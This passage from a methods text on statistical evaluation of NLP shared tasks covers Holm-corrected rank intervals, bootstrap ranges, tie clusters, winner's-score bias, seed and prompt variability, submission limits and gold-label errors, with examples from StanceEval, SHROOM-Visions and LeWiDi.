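Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results are significant, but 0.030 is above 0.025, so the procedure stops. The last result is therefore not significant either, even though 0.040 is below 0.05. With Bonferroni, only the first result would be significant. Pairwise tests on a leaderboard depend on each other because each team appears in 20 of the 210 pairs, but Holm's guarantee holds under any dependence.

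Software often reports adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests left at that step, then raises any result smaller than the previous one to match it. In the example, the adjusted values are 0.040, 0.045, 0.060 and 0.060.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a Python library for comparing language models, applies Holm's correction to a published table of nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs. After the correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. They were the last three tests in the sequence, so the smallest of their uncorrected p-values must have been about 0.022. At least two of the three gaps would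 have been significant without the correction.

The models' answers to individual questions are not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test and describes the count of three nonsignificant gaps as an upper bound. A paired test might well have found all eight gaps significant. The three gaps would be significant if the two scores in each pair had a correlation of only 0.2, and the median correlation in Yeh's comparisons of different methods was 0.38.

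### From tests to rank intervals

A rank interval is the range of places a system could hold, given the uncertainty in the scores. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe a way to build one from pairwise tests. They give the best system the highest rank number, but the version below ranks the best system 1, as leaderboards usually do.

1. For every ordered pair of systems, test whether the first is better than the second. With M systems this makes M(M − 1) one-sided tests, two for each pair.
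2. Apply Holm's correction to the p-values.
3. For each system, count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse.

The ends of the interval are then

best possible rank = 1 + number of systems significantly better

worst possible rank = M − number of systems significantly worse

The one-sided tests are safe here because the procedure runs them in both directions, so nobody picks a direction after seeing who won.

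Suppose five systems, A to E, score 84.0, 82.6, 81.0, 80.1 and 75.0, and the gap between any two has a standard error of 1 point. Ten of the 20 tests check whether the lower-scoring system is better, and all ten have p-values above 0.5. The table shows the other ten tests.

| Claim | Gap | One-sided p | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D each beat E | 5.1 to 9.0 | < 0.000001 | 0.0025 to 0.0029 | yes |
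| A beats D | 3.9 | 0.00005 | 0.0031 | yes |
| A beats C | 3.0 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | yes |
| B beats D | 2.5 | 0.0062 | 0.0036 | no |
| B beats C | 1.6 | 0.055 | – | no |
| A beats B | 1.4 | 0.081 | – | no |
| C beats D | 0.9 | 0.184 | – | no |

No system is significantly better than A, and three are significantly worse, so A's interval is 1 to 2 (5 − 3 = 2). No system is significantly better than B, and only E is significantly worse, so B's interval is 1 to 4. A is significantly better than both C and D, and only E is significantly worse than them, so each has an interval of 2 to 4. E is fifth because all four other systems are significantly better.

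### Intervals for one system and for all at once

Over repeated test sets, intervals computed as in the example would contain the true ranks of all five systems at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this simultaneous coverage.

An interval for a single system chosen in advance can be narrower. The analyst applies Holm's correction at the 2.5% level to the four tests of whether another system is better than the chosen system, and separately, at the same level, to the four tests of whether the chosen system is better than another. For system B, the test of whether B beats D now has a threshold of 0.025/3 = 0.0083 instead of 0.0036, and the result is significant. This shrinks B's interval from 1–4 to 1–3 and D's from 2–4 to 3–4. Each interval has 95% coverage by itself (marginal coverage), but the chance that at least one of the five is wrong can be higher than 5%.

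A team that only wants to know its own place can use the narrower intervals. They do not suit a statement about the winner, because readers identify the winner after seeing the scores, and the top system is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Readers may pick out any row of a published leaderboard, so the leaderboard needs intervals that are valid for all systems at once.

The accuracies in the full StanceEval table, from the overview by Albalawi and colleagues, are enough to put limits on JLShen's interval in Track 1. The worst case is again that JLShen shares no errors with the other team. Against rabia_naz, in 12th place, JLShen would be the only one right on 98 tweets and the only one wrong on 50, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00005. That is below even the strictest threshold for 420 one-sided tests, 0.00012, and the nine teams further down are even easier to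 separate from JLShen. Against SRK AI Lab, in eighth place, the split would be 77 to 50 and p would be about 0.01, which is too high to separate the two teams. JLShen's interval for accuracy is therefore 1 to 11 at its widest. Without the correction, its lowest possible place in the same worst case was seventh.

If the other teams made all of JLShen's errors and more of their own, only ZHR and HardStance would be too close to JLShen to separate, and the interval would be 1 to 3. ZHR has 1 fewer correct label than JLShen, and HardStance has 11 fewer. The published table isn't enough to narrow this down further, but the organisers could in a few minutes with the teams' predictions.

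For F1, the p-values can come from one-sided randomisation tests with enough rounds. A test with R rounds cannot give a p-value below 1/(R + 1), so with 420 tests, each test needs about 8,400 rounds before its result can pass the strictest threshold. With 10,000 rounds, a result would fail that threshold if even one random gap were as large as the observed one. For a contest of this size, 100,000 rounds would be safer.

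The choice of unit affects rank intervals as much as the interval for a single score. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the instructions. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate evidence, they could give every model a single rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three of them included fourth place. They also counted a model as better only if its lead was significantly larger than 2 points. The intervals then overlapped even with every answer treated as separate evidence, because many of the statistically significant differences were small.

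All these intervals describe the systems' order on average over the population the test set came from. A user with a new dataset may care more about the rank a system would have there. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs a range for that rank, called a prediction interval, from the rank intervals on many datasets. Adding items to each dataset may not narrow this range, since a system may really be better on some datasets than on others. The method needs at least three datasets to give an informative range, so StanceEval's two tracks would be too few.

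### Ranges read off bootstrap resamples

A simpler way to get a range of ranks is to draw thousands of bootstrap resamples of the test set, rank the systems on each, and take the middle 95% of each system's ranks. It needs no pairwise tests and works for any metric, but the ranges can be too narrow when several systems are equally good.

Neuhof and Benjamini tested this with simulated leaderboards of 10 or 30 models. Two models that tie for first place have a true rank of 1 to 2, and an interval counted as correct only if it contained the whole range. The intended coverage was between 90% and 98%.

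| Method | Coverage without ties | Coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap ranks | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 99.9% | 98.4% |

The bootstrap fails with ties because all the resamples come from one test set. A system that was lucky on that test set will be near the top in most of the resamples, even if a dozen others are just as good. Requiring an interval to contain every tied rank is a strict standard, and few contest systems are exactly equal. But having many nearly equal systems should cause a milder version of this problem, at least for the best and the worst of them.

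With Holm's correction, by contrast, coverage was above the intended level and the intervals were wider than necessary. The extra width may matter little in practice. Neuhof and Benjamini compared their corrected intervals with the ranges reported by Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The two were identical for about half of the 45 models, and the corrected intervals were mostly wider for the rest.

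### Rank uncertainty in SHROOM-Visions 2026

SHROOM-Visions 2026 is one of the few shared tasks whose organisers published rank intervals. Its 27 teams built systems to find hallucinations, meaning statements about an image that the image does not support. The systems gave each character of an answer a probability of belonging to a hallucination, and sorted the hallucinations into five types. The main leaderboard in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* uses a correlation instead of F1. For each type of hallucination, the correlation measures how closely a system's probabilities follow the share of annotators who marked each character.

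The organisers drew 25,000 bootstrap resamples and ranked the systems on each. These are the top five in English.

| Team | Score | Mean rank | 95% rank interval | P(> next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | 0.433 | 2.9 | 1 to 10 | 0.45 |
| vroom-vroom | 0.425 | 3.1 | 1 to 9 | 0.45 |
| medusa | 0.417 | 3.7 | 1 to 12 | 0.32 |
| dynamos | 0.388 | 5.2 | 1 to 12 | 0.38 |
| champ | 0.372 | 6.5 | 1 to 15 | 0.40 |

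TÜRKSAT has the highest score, but its mean rank is 2.9 because resampling can only keep the leader in place or move it down. All five rank intervals include first place.

The organisers define the last column in two opposite ways. In the text it is the probability that a team outranks the team one place below, but in the caption it is the probability that the lower team does better. The caption's definition fits the numbers. A team with a higher score should win more than half of the resamples, so the 0.45 for TÜRKSAT and vroom-vroom must be vroom-vroom's share, which means TÜRKSAT won about 55%. The value also falls as the score gap grows, from 0.45 for a gap of 0.008 to 0.32 for a gap of 0.029.

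A low value in this column indicates clear separation, but the table's legend reverses the scale, labelling values of 0.95 or more "robust separation" and values of 0.20 or less "possible inversion". In the Chinese table, an entry called Testing scored 0.300 and the next one scored 0.255. The value for this pair is 0.09, so the higher entry won about 91% of the resamples, yet under the legend the pair would count as a possible inversion. The organisers also write that vroom-vroom's lead over TÜRKSAT in Chinese, at 0.35, comes closer to significance than most others. That lead is clearer than the one in English, but 0.35 means that vroom-vroom won about 65% of the resamples. Their general conclusion, that the resamples do not separate neighbours near the top, is the same under either reading.

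The width of the intervals is a larger problem. One baseline never marks any hallucinations, so it scores 1 on answers that contain none and 0 on all others. Its English score of 0.155 is therefore the proportion of the 1,201 test answers without hallucinations, and its 95% interval should be about 0.135 to 0.175. The table gives 0.03 to 0.30, which would fit a sample of about 28 answers. For another metric, on which the baseline earns the same 1s and 0s, the table gives 0.07 to 0.25. The two intervals should be the same, so something probably went wrong in the resampling.

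If the same error affected the other systems, TÜRKSAT's true rank interval is narrower than 1 to 10. Reducing the noise by the factor that corrects the baseline's interval would lower vroom-vroom's chance of beating TÜRKSAT in a resample from 0.45 to about 0.2, so first place would still be uncertain. But the chance that dynamos beats medusa would fall from 0.32 to below 0.01, which would clearly separate third and fourth place. The organisers could check this by rerunning the resampling with all 1,201 answers in each draw.

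### Sorting systems into tie clusters

Some organisers group systems into clusters and give every system in a cluster the same rank. At LeWiDi-2025, the contest on predicting annotator disagreement, Leonardelli and colleagues started with the best system on each dataset and tied it with every system that was not significantly different from it at the 5% level. They then started a new cluster with the best remaining system and compared the systems below with that one.

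They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which sorts the per-item differences between two systems by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same system. It needs a score for each item, so it suits their distance measures but not F1. For F1, a randomisation test could replace it in the same procedure.

The WMT machine translation contests have traditionally used a stricter rule. Their organisers draw a line between two clusters only if every system above it is significantly better than every system below it, based on human ratings and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a relative of the signed-rank test for scores that do not come in pairs. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) presents a matrix of these tests for the official WMT22 ratings, showing which pairs of systems differ. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation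 Systems* (2025), 36 teams took part in 2025 and human evaluation typically covered 18 systems for each language pair, which makes 153 pairs of systems to compare.

The two rules give quite different results for the five invented systems. The table uses the Holm-corrected tests from above for both.

| System | Score | Rank interval (all at once) | Rank by the LeWiDi rule | Rank by the WMT rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
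| A | 84.0 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 82.6 | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 81.0 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 80.1 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 75.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The LeWiDi and WMT rules differ when system A is not significantly better than B, and B is not significantly better than C, but A is significantly better than C. No set of clusters can represent all three results. The LeWiDi rule ranks B above C even though the test found no significant difference between them, while the WMT rule puts A and C in the same cluster even though A is significantly better. With many closely spaced systems, the WMT rule can put every system in one cluster, even if the top system is far ahead of the bottom one.

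In the LeWiDi-2025 results, a cluster boundary separated two teams with similar scores. On the logical inference dataset, where lower scores are better, BoN Appetite Team led the second cluster with 0.356. Opt-ICL scored 0.449 and shared third place with it, while cklwanfifa scored 0.469 and came sixth. The rule compares both teams only with the cluster's leader, so Opt-ICL tied with BoN Appetite Team despite a gap of 0.093 but finished three places above cklwanfifa with a gap of 0.020. These ranks count towards the overall ranking, so where such a boundary falls can affect the final order.

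Rank intervals avoid the problem because they can overlap. Another solution is to label the systems with letters, so that two systems share a letter only if the tests did not separate them. Here A would get *a*, B would get *a* and *b*, C and D would get *b*, and E would get *c*. This method is common in biology and agriculture and, unlike rank intervals, shows which pairs differ. With 21 teams, though, it can require many letters, and rank intervals are easier to read.

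### Why the winner's score tends to be too high

Any system's score depends partly on luck, and the system that finishes first probably had more good luck than the others. Its score therefore overestimates its true performance on average, although the score of a system chosen before the scores were known would not.

If 21 equally good systems had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value on average. But systems tend to fail on the same items, and luck that they all share does not help to decide who wins. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the expected excess is

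1.9 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors

The standard error of JLShen's F_avg2 is at least 1.3 points. If 21 equally good systems each had a standard error of 1.3 points, the winner's score would be about 2.5 points too high if their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 points with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.1 points with a correlation of 0.8.

The StanceEval systems are clearly not equal, since their F_avg2 scores in Track 1 range from 0.66 to 0.90. A team far behind has no real chance of winning by luck, so only the close contenders add to the excess in the winner's score. With two equal systems, the factor of 1.9 falls to 0.56. If JLShen and ZHR were equally good and the only real contenders, and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score would be about half a point too high, which is more than the 0.34 points between them.

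The same thing happens when a team submits many versions and keeps the best. In both cases, the remedy is to score the chosen system again on new items. Organisers with the budget for extra annotation could hold back a second test set for the top few teams, which would give an unbiased score for the winner and a second check on how those teams rank.

### One winner or a tied top group

Organizers have good reasons to name a single winner. The system with the highest score is usually the best guess at the best system, even if its lead is not significant. A prize for the highest score is easy to announce in advance and hard to dispute, whereas the members of a tied group depend on the test, the significance level and the clustering rule. Tied groups also grow as the evidence gets weaker. A contest with 50 test items might have a dozen joint winners, most of them worse than the best one.

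But readers take first place to mean that a system is the best. If another test set of the same kind could easily have reversed the order, the extra credit that first place gets over second is mostly due to luck. A tied group also gives users a reason to compare the systems on other grounds.

Organisers can give the prize to the team with the highest score and still publish the uncertainty in the ranking. They can list the teams by score, print a rank interval beside each, and describe the top team as having the highest score rather than the best system. Where two leaders are as close as JLShen and ZHR in Track 1, the overview paper should call them joint leaders. This would help a newspaper choosing between them, because JLShen's system depends on commercial models from several companies, while ZHR's uses three open models that the newspaper could run on its own computers.

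## Why a significant gap may not show a better method

If a paired test finds one StanceEval submission significantly better than another, the first system would probably also do better on new tweets of the same kind. The result is much weaker evidence that the first system's method is better. The test accounts only for random variation from tweet to tweet, but a gap can also come from luck in training, the wording of a prompt, the choice of which version to submit, or errors in the gold labels.

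### Luck in training

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different systems. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) measured how often a significance test would make the difference between two such systems look like a difference between methods.

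They trained a BiLSTM-CRF, a network then common for labelling words in sentences, 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the seed. They assigned half the models to "method A" and half to "method B", although the two methods were identical, and compared models from the two halves with a bootstrap test at the 5% level. In a second experiment, they trained 50 models for each method and compared the two that scored best on the development data, as a contest team might choose its entry. If the test were a valid comparison of methods, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly in either experiment.

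| Task | Significant, single runs | Significant, best of 50 | Largest gap, single runs (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005, entities | 29.0% | 24.9% | 2.53 |
| ACE 2005, events | 34.5% | 29.1% | 9.04 |
| CoNLL-2000, phrases | 18.4% | 15.8% | 0.56 |
| CoNLL-2003, English names | 31.0% | 21.7% | 1.69 |
| CoNLL-2003, German names | 33.2% | 25.7% | 3.36 |
| GermEval 2014, German names | 26.8% | 16.7% | 2.38 |
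| TempEval-3, events | 10.7% | 9.4% | 2.99 |

The rate of significant differences depends on how much scores vary between seeds, relative to the smallest significant gap. On the English CoNLL-2003 data, a gap of about 0.42 points was significant, and 5% of the single-run pairs differed by more than 0.83. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, those two figures imply that about 32% of pairs would differ significantly, close to the observed 31%. A larger test set would make this problem worse, because it would lower the threshold without making the models more alike.

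Choosing the best of 50 runs helped only a little, because a model's development score was weakly correlated with its test score. The rank correlation was 0.23 on the English CoNLL-2003 data and never above 0.42. In an example from Reimers and Gurevych, two models from one method both score 78% on the development data, but their true scores are 80% and 76%, and they score 81% and 75% on the test set. The method beats a rival at 79% only if the team happens to pick the first model.

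The null hypothesis of the significance test is that two particular models are equally good. Models trained with different seeds often aren't, so rejecting the hypothesis is frequently correct. But this doesn't show that the method behind the better model is also better. Reimers and Gurevych found that mistaken conclusion in a SemEval-2017 overview paper, which called the winning team's model "the best overall system".

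### Comparing several runs of each method

Reimers and Gurevych instead propose training each method several times and comparing the two sets of scores. One version compares the average scores with Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both methods' scores vary equally. The other uses a rank-based test to check whether a random run of one method beats a random run of the other more than half the time. With 25 runs of each method, both versions found a significant difference between the identical methods in 4.6% to 5.2% of comparisons, about as often as expected.

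They recommend at least six runs per team because, with n pairs of runs, the smallest two-sided p-value the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. Six runs may still be too few to detect a small difference. For ACE events, 95% of the gaps between identical methods were below 4.32 points when comparing single runs, 1.93 when comparing averages of five runs, and 0.97 when comparing averages of 20.

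These tests treat the test items as fixed, so they can't replace the paired test. A claim about methods on new tweets has to allow for both kinds of chance. Let s be the standard error of the gap from the sampling of items, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across seeds. With r runs of each method, the standard error of the average gap is roughly

√(s² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/r)

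For two leading systems in StanceEval's Track 1, s might be 1.5 points, which would make a gap of 2.9 points significant. If each method's score also varies by 1 point across seeds, a gap between single runs has to reach 4.0 points to be evidence that one method is better. Averaging six runs of each method lowers this threshold to 3.2 points, but no number of runs can lower it below 2.9.

A variation of 1 point is realistic for this task. In *TTLab at StanceEval-2026*, Verma, Abusaleh and Mehler (2026) retrained their stance classifier with several seeds and scored it on the 619 development tweets. The standard deviation of F_avg2 was between 0.2 and 1.4 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation of F1 for the rare class None reached 10.8 points.

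The team reports that telling the model each tweet's sentiment raised F_avg2 by 1.38 points, from 84.90 to 86.28. But the version without sentiment had a standard deviation of 1.38 over three seeds, and Welch's t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2. Sentiment may well help, but three runs are too few to show it.

### Variation in large language models

The result of fine-tuning a large language model, which means training it further on new examples, also depends on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The models always chose the most probable next word when answering, so the 7.7-point range came from training alone. This range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that the researchers had been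 interpreting. In the lowest-scoring run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

To plan a comparison, they use the formula

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

where n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation across seeds and Δ is the true difference. This gives 90% power at the 5% level. With their σ of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point difference needs about 11 runs per method and a 3.2-point difference about 40. With a σ of 1 point, a 1-point difference needs 21. Three runs give only a crude estimate of σ, though. If the scores were normally distributed, the 95% interval for this one would run from about 2 to 28 points.

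Most of the leading StanceEval entries prompted existing models rather than training new ones. Their scores can still vary between runs because many models choose their words partly at random. *Jais 3* (2026), which evaluates an Arabic language model, ran every benchmark three times and found that almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point. Results varied most on small benchmarks, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points on one that had 100 questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) also found that the random seed mattered most on small test sets.

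A model's average score can stay stable across runs even when many of its individual results change. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times on each of 28 physics software tasks. The standard deviation of a model's average score was only about 1.3 points, but 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task switched between pass and fail at least once. Overall scores can also vary much more than this. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), which rates models on programming contests, MiniMax-M2 was rated 1832, 1503 and 1483 in three runs on the same problems, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 29 points.

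Random word choice is less of a problem for a significance test than the training seed. If a model draws its answer to each tweet separately, the random variation is independent across tweets, and a paired test on one run already allows for it. But random word choice can decide a close ranking. If a system's answers to 10% of the Track 1 tweets were coin tosses, two runs would typically differ by about four correct labels, which is more than JLShen's one-label lead over ZHR.

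Turning off the random choice makes the score more repeatable but doesn't make it a more precise estimate. With it turned off, the scores from three runs of one model in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task tested. The paper warns against using this figure as a confidence interval, because all three runs used the same test items.

### The effect of the prompt

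A prompt affects every answer, so a paired test on one prompt can't show whether a result would hold with another. Dalerci and colleagues ranked 15 models on their German benchmark under three prompts that differed in how specific they were. On the overall score, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.683, so about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. One model moved seven places. Most of these changes were in the middle of the ranking, where a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places.

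Even prompt changes that don't affect meaning can change how models rank. In *Brittlebench* (2026), when stray quotation marks and line breaks were added to prompts without examples, the new rankings of six models correlated with the original rankings at only 0.63 to 0.67. Rankings were more stable when the prompts included examples, but the mildest changes still altered them in about half the tasks.

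Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested how well models choose the right dictionary sense of a word. Models scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher with a prompt that included surrounding sentences and synonyms than with a minimal one. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 with the minimal prompt (92.4% vs. 91.8%), but lower with the fuller one (92.7% vs. 94.2%). In a contest, the choice of prompt would therefore have changed which model appeared better.

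The prompt is part of a team's system, so a team that writes a better one deserves its higher score. But readers may wrongly credit the gap to something else, such as the choice of model or the use of retrieved examples. To check whether retrieved examples help, for instance, a team can run its system with and without them, using several reasonable prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) summarises results from multiple prompts with the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across prompts and the average correlation between the rankings that different prompts produce.

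An entry based on a language model should therefore report the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the full prompt and the sampling settings. It should also report the mean and standard deviation over several complete runs, and the scores of a few alternative prompts on development data. The dates matter because companies can change a hosted model, which Alamr and colleagues list as a limit on reproducing their own result. If the system votes over repeated answers, as Saigum's StanceEval entry does with ten answers per tweet, one complete run includes all the answers and the vote.

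For trained systems, Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, also ask researchers to report the settings they searched, the ranges they tried and the number of trials. They recommend basing the number of runs on the variation observed. The number of prompts tried is equivalent to the number of trials, so teams should report it too.

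### Choosing among many submissions

The formula for the luck in a winner's score, c × √(1 − ρ) standard errors, also applies when a team submits several equally good versions of its system and keeps the best. The factor c, which was 1.9 for 21 teams, then depends on the number of versions instead of the number of teams. Versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the correlation ρ between their scores is probably high. The next table applies the formula to the submission limits of several contests, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and a standard error of 1.3 points.

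| Contest | Test submissions allowed | c | Expected excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2025 Task 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SemEval-2026 Task 9 (POLAR) | 3 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| TalentCLEF | 5 | 1.16 | 0.7 |
| MultiMediate 2026 | 20 per task | 1.87 | 1.1 |
| SemEval-2026 Task 5 | 1 a day, about 23 in all | 1.93 | 1.1 |

The limits come from the contests' own announcements. The organisers of SemEval-2025 Task 9 confirmed their limit in reply to GauravPadole's forum question *Ambiguity in number of submissions in Eval Phase* (2025). The others are in POLAR Shared Task's *Important Dates and Task Phases* (2026), TalentCLEF's rules, MultiMediate's *Updates on test set evaluations* (2026) and Gehring's *Evaluation Phase Starting Now* (2026).

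The table shows what would happen if teams saw their test scores and could enter the best version. POLAR's rule that only the last submission counts doesn't prevent this, because a team that sees its scores can send the best file again. If the scores stay hidden until the end, the team can't use them to choose a version, and the excess disappears. The 999 submissions POLAR allowed in the development phase can make a development score far too optimistic, but they don't bias the score on separate test data.

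Feedback inflates a team's score more when the team combines what it learns from several submissions. Suppose a system cannot decide between Favor and Against on 50 of the Track 1 tweets, and its team guesses at random on them in each of 20 submissions. The best submission will have about 7 more correct guesses than average, which adds 1.9 points to its accuracy. But if the team reverses the guesses in every submission that scored below average and then takes a majority vote over all 20, it will get about 10 more tweets right than by guessing, a gain of 2.8 points that would not carry over to new tweets.

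StanceEval's organisers excluded teams that probed for the labels in this way. They don't report how many submissions the ranked teams made, so readers cannot estimate the excess in their scores. Albalawi and colleagues note that JLShen used leaderboard scores to identify its system's errors and adjust its predictions, especially in Track 1. If those were test scores, the adjustment may account for part of the 0.34-point lead. It may equally have corrected a real weakness, since the main error was labelling None tweets as Favor or Against, which other systems did too.

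Hiding all test scores until the end is the simplest protection. Organisers who want a live leaderboard can compute it on one part of the test set and the final ranking on the rest, although halving a test set of 352 tweets would raise the standard error by about 40%. They can also show a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeat the old one, so that teams learn little from small, random changes.

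Combining several models can also raise a score, and this gain is often real. In a task with two labels, if three systems were each right on 80% of tweets and made unrelated errors, a majority vote would be right on 89.6%. But real systems share many of their errors. Alamr and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,400 tweets about women's empowerment, and the vote was wrong on 153. On 99 of those tweets, all three models chose the same wrong label, so weighting their votes differently could not have corrected the result.

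A vote among six models may beat a single model because it combines more models, whatever prompts or examples either system uses. A fair test of the prompt would give both systems the same number of models. Ensembles also give a team more versions to choose from. Ten models give 1,023 possible combinations, and the one that scores best on the development data has probably benefited from luck on that data.

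### Errors in the gold labels

Some items that a system gets "wrong" have an incorrect gold label. This matters little when systems make many real errors, but it can decide the ranking when they make few. Philippov and colleagues examined a standard word-sense test of 4,917 items that other researchers had already corrected once. They used eight versions of GPT-5.5 to label the items and flagged the 363 where at least six of the eight labels differed from the existing one.

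Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items independently, without knowing which sense was the existing label or which one a model had predicted. If at least two chose the same sense, that sense became the new label. The researchers removed an item if at least two reviewers could not answer or all three chose different senses. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861.

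They then scored the same predictions against all three sets of labels. The figures are accuracy in percent on the same 4,861 items.

| System | Original labels | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

Each set of labels has a different leader. SANDWiCH, a system trained specifically for this task, is first on the original labels but about ten points behind on the latest ones. The other three systems all score near 95% on the latest labels, and the differences among them are not significant in paired tests after correction for three comparisons. The largest of these differences, 0.68 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, has an uncorrected p-value of 0.03.

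The researchers' method of finding errors may favour GPT-5.5, because they could change a label only where most versions of GPT-5.5 disputed it. The second correction raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points and Gemini's by 2.8, a 1-point difference that is larger than GPT-5.5's final lead. However, Claude Fable 5 came out after the researchers had chosen the items, and it still gained 3.3 points. The evidence is therefore convincing for the large shift towards language models but not for the order of the top three.

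The second correction changed 4.3% of the labels, about six times the largest gap among the top three. This comparison is a useful warning, but the overall error rate doesn't show whether a ranking is wrong. Correcting a label leaves the accuracy gap between two systems unchanged if both gave the same answer, but moves it by two answers if one gave the old label and the other gave the new one. A lead of L correct answers can therefore be reversed only if more than L/2 labels are wrong on items where the systems disagree.

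Correcting a single wrong label could reverse JLShen's one-tweet lead in accuracy over ZHR in Track 1. Reversing ZHR's six-tweet lead in Track 2 would take at least four corrections, or 0.6% of the labels. Label errors that match the tendencies of one kind of system are more serious than random ones, as SANDWiCH's fall suggests. Random errors are less of a problem because they affect all systems similarly and mostly shrink the gaps. With three classes and 5% of labels wrong at random, an accuracy gap shrinks by about 7.5% on average.

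Many StanceEval labels could be disputed. Albalawi and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on the stance of 63% of the 996 test tweets, and at least two agreed on 95.6%. The annotators therefore disagreed on roughly 370 tweets, including about 44 that received three different labels. A fourth annotator settled the disagreements. Most of the disputed labels may be right, but the lead in Track 1 is small enough that a few wrong ones would matter.

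Organisers who have kept the individual annotations can check how much the ranking depends on them:

1. Mark every item on which the annotators disagreed, and rescore all systems without those items.
2. Put the items back, and replace the gold label of each disputed item with the label of one annotator drawn at random.
3. Rescore all systems, using the full F1 calculation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and record how often each system comes first.

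Step 1 leaves an easier test set, so most scores should rise, and only changes in ranking are informative. The random draws in step 2 discard the fourth annotator's judgement and probably exaggerate the uncertainty. If the leader stays first anyway, the result is robust. If it doesn't, new annotators can review the items on which the leading systems disagree, without seeing the old labels or the systems' answers. They should also review a random sample of the other items, to find label errors that these disagreements don't reveal.

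### What one entry per team can support

A contest with one entry per team can still provide evidence about methods when many entries show the same pattern. Albalawi and colleagues conclude that systems based on large language models dominated the top of both StanceEval tracks, while those that only fine-tuned smaller Arabic models tended to rank lower. This pattern is better evidence than a gap between two teams because one lucky run cannot produce it. The organisers also cite comparisons within teams, such as saliyah's finding that prompted language models consistently beat fine-tuned smaller ones across more than forty configurations.

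The organisers' baselines support the pattern more clearly in Track 1 than in Track 2. The organisers fine-tuned seven smaller models with identical settings and prompted three large ones. In Track 1, all three large models had a higher F_avg2 than any of the smaller ones. In Track 2, MARBERT, one of the smaller models, scored 0.722 and beat two of the three large models. The large models each had at least 70 billion parameters, so even in Track 1 the comparison cannot separate the benefit of prompting from the benefit of size.

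Explanations of why particular teams did well need more caution. The overview paper says teams using balanced examples or explicit thresholds, such as JLShen, did better on F_avg3, the score that includes None. But JLShen was fifth on F_avg3 in Track 1, behind ZHR, Thakaa, HardStance and NAMAA. Even if it had been first, we couldn't credit the threshold, because its system differed from the others in too many other ways.

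An ablation provides the missing comparison by removing or replacing one component and keeping the rest. Alamr and colleagues (the Thakaa team) tested three versions of their Track 1 method on 450 labelled tweets from another collection and later reported the official scores for all three.

| Version | F_avg2, other collection | F_avg2, official test |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 79.45 | 79.51 |
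| Eight random examples about women driving | 84.78 | 83.85 |
| Eight examples similar to the tweet | 89.04 | 85.22 |

On the other collection, both steps significantly improved accuracy. The official scores are in the same order, which is useful support because the team did not use them to choose its components. But choosing similar examples added 4.3 points on the first set and only 1.4 on the second, possibly because the examples came from the same collection as the first set of test tweets. The experiment is good evidence that labelled examples on the target help, but weaker evidence of how much similarity adds.

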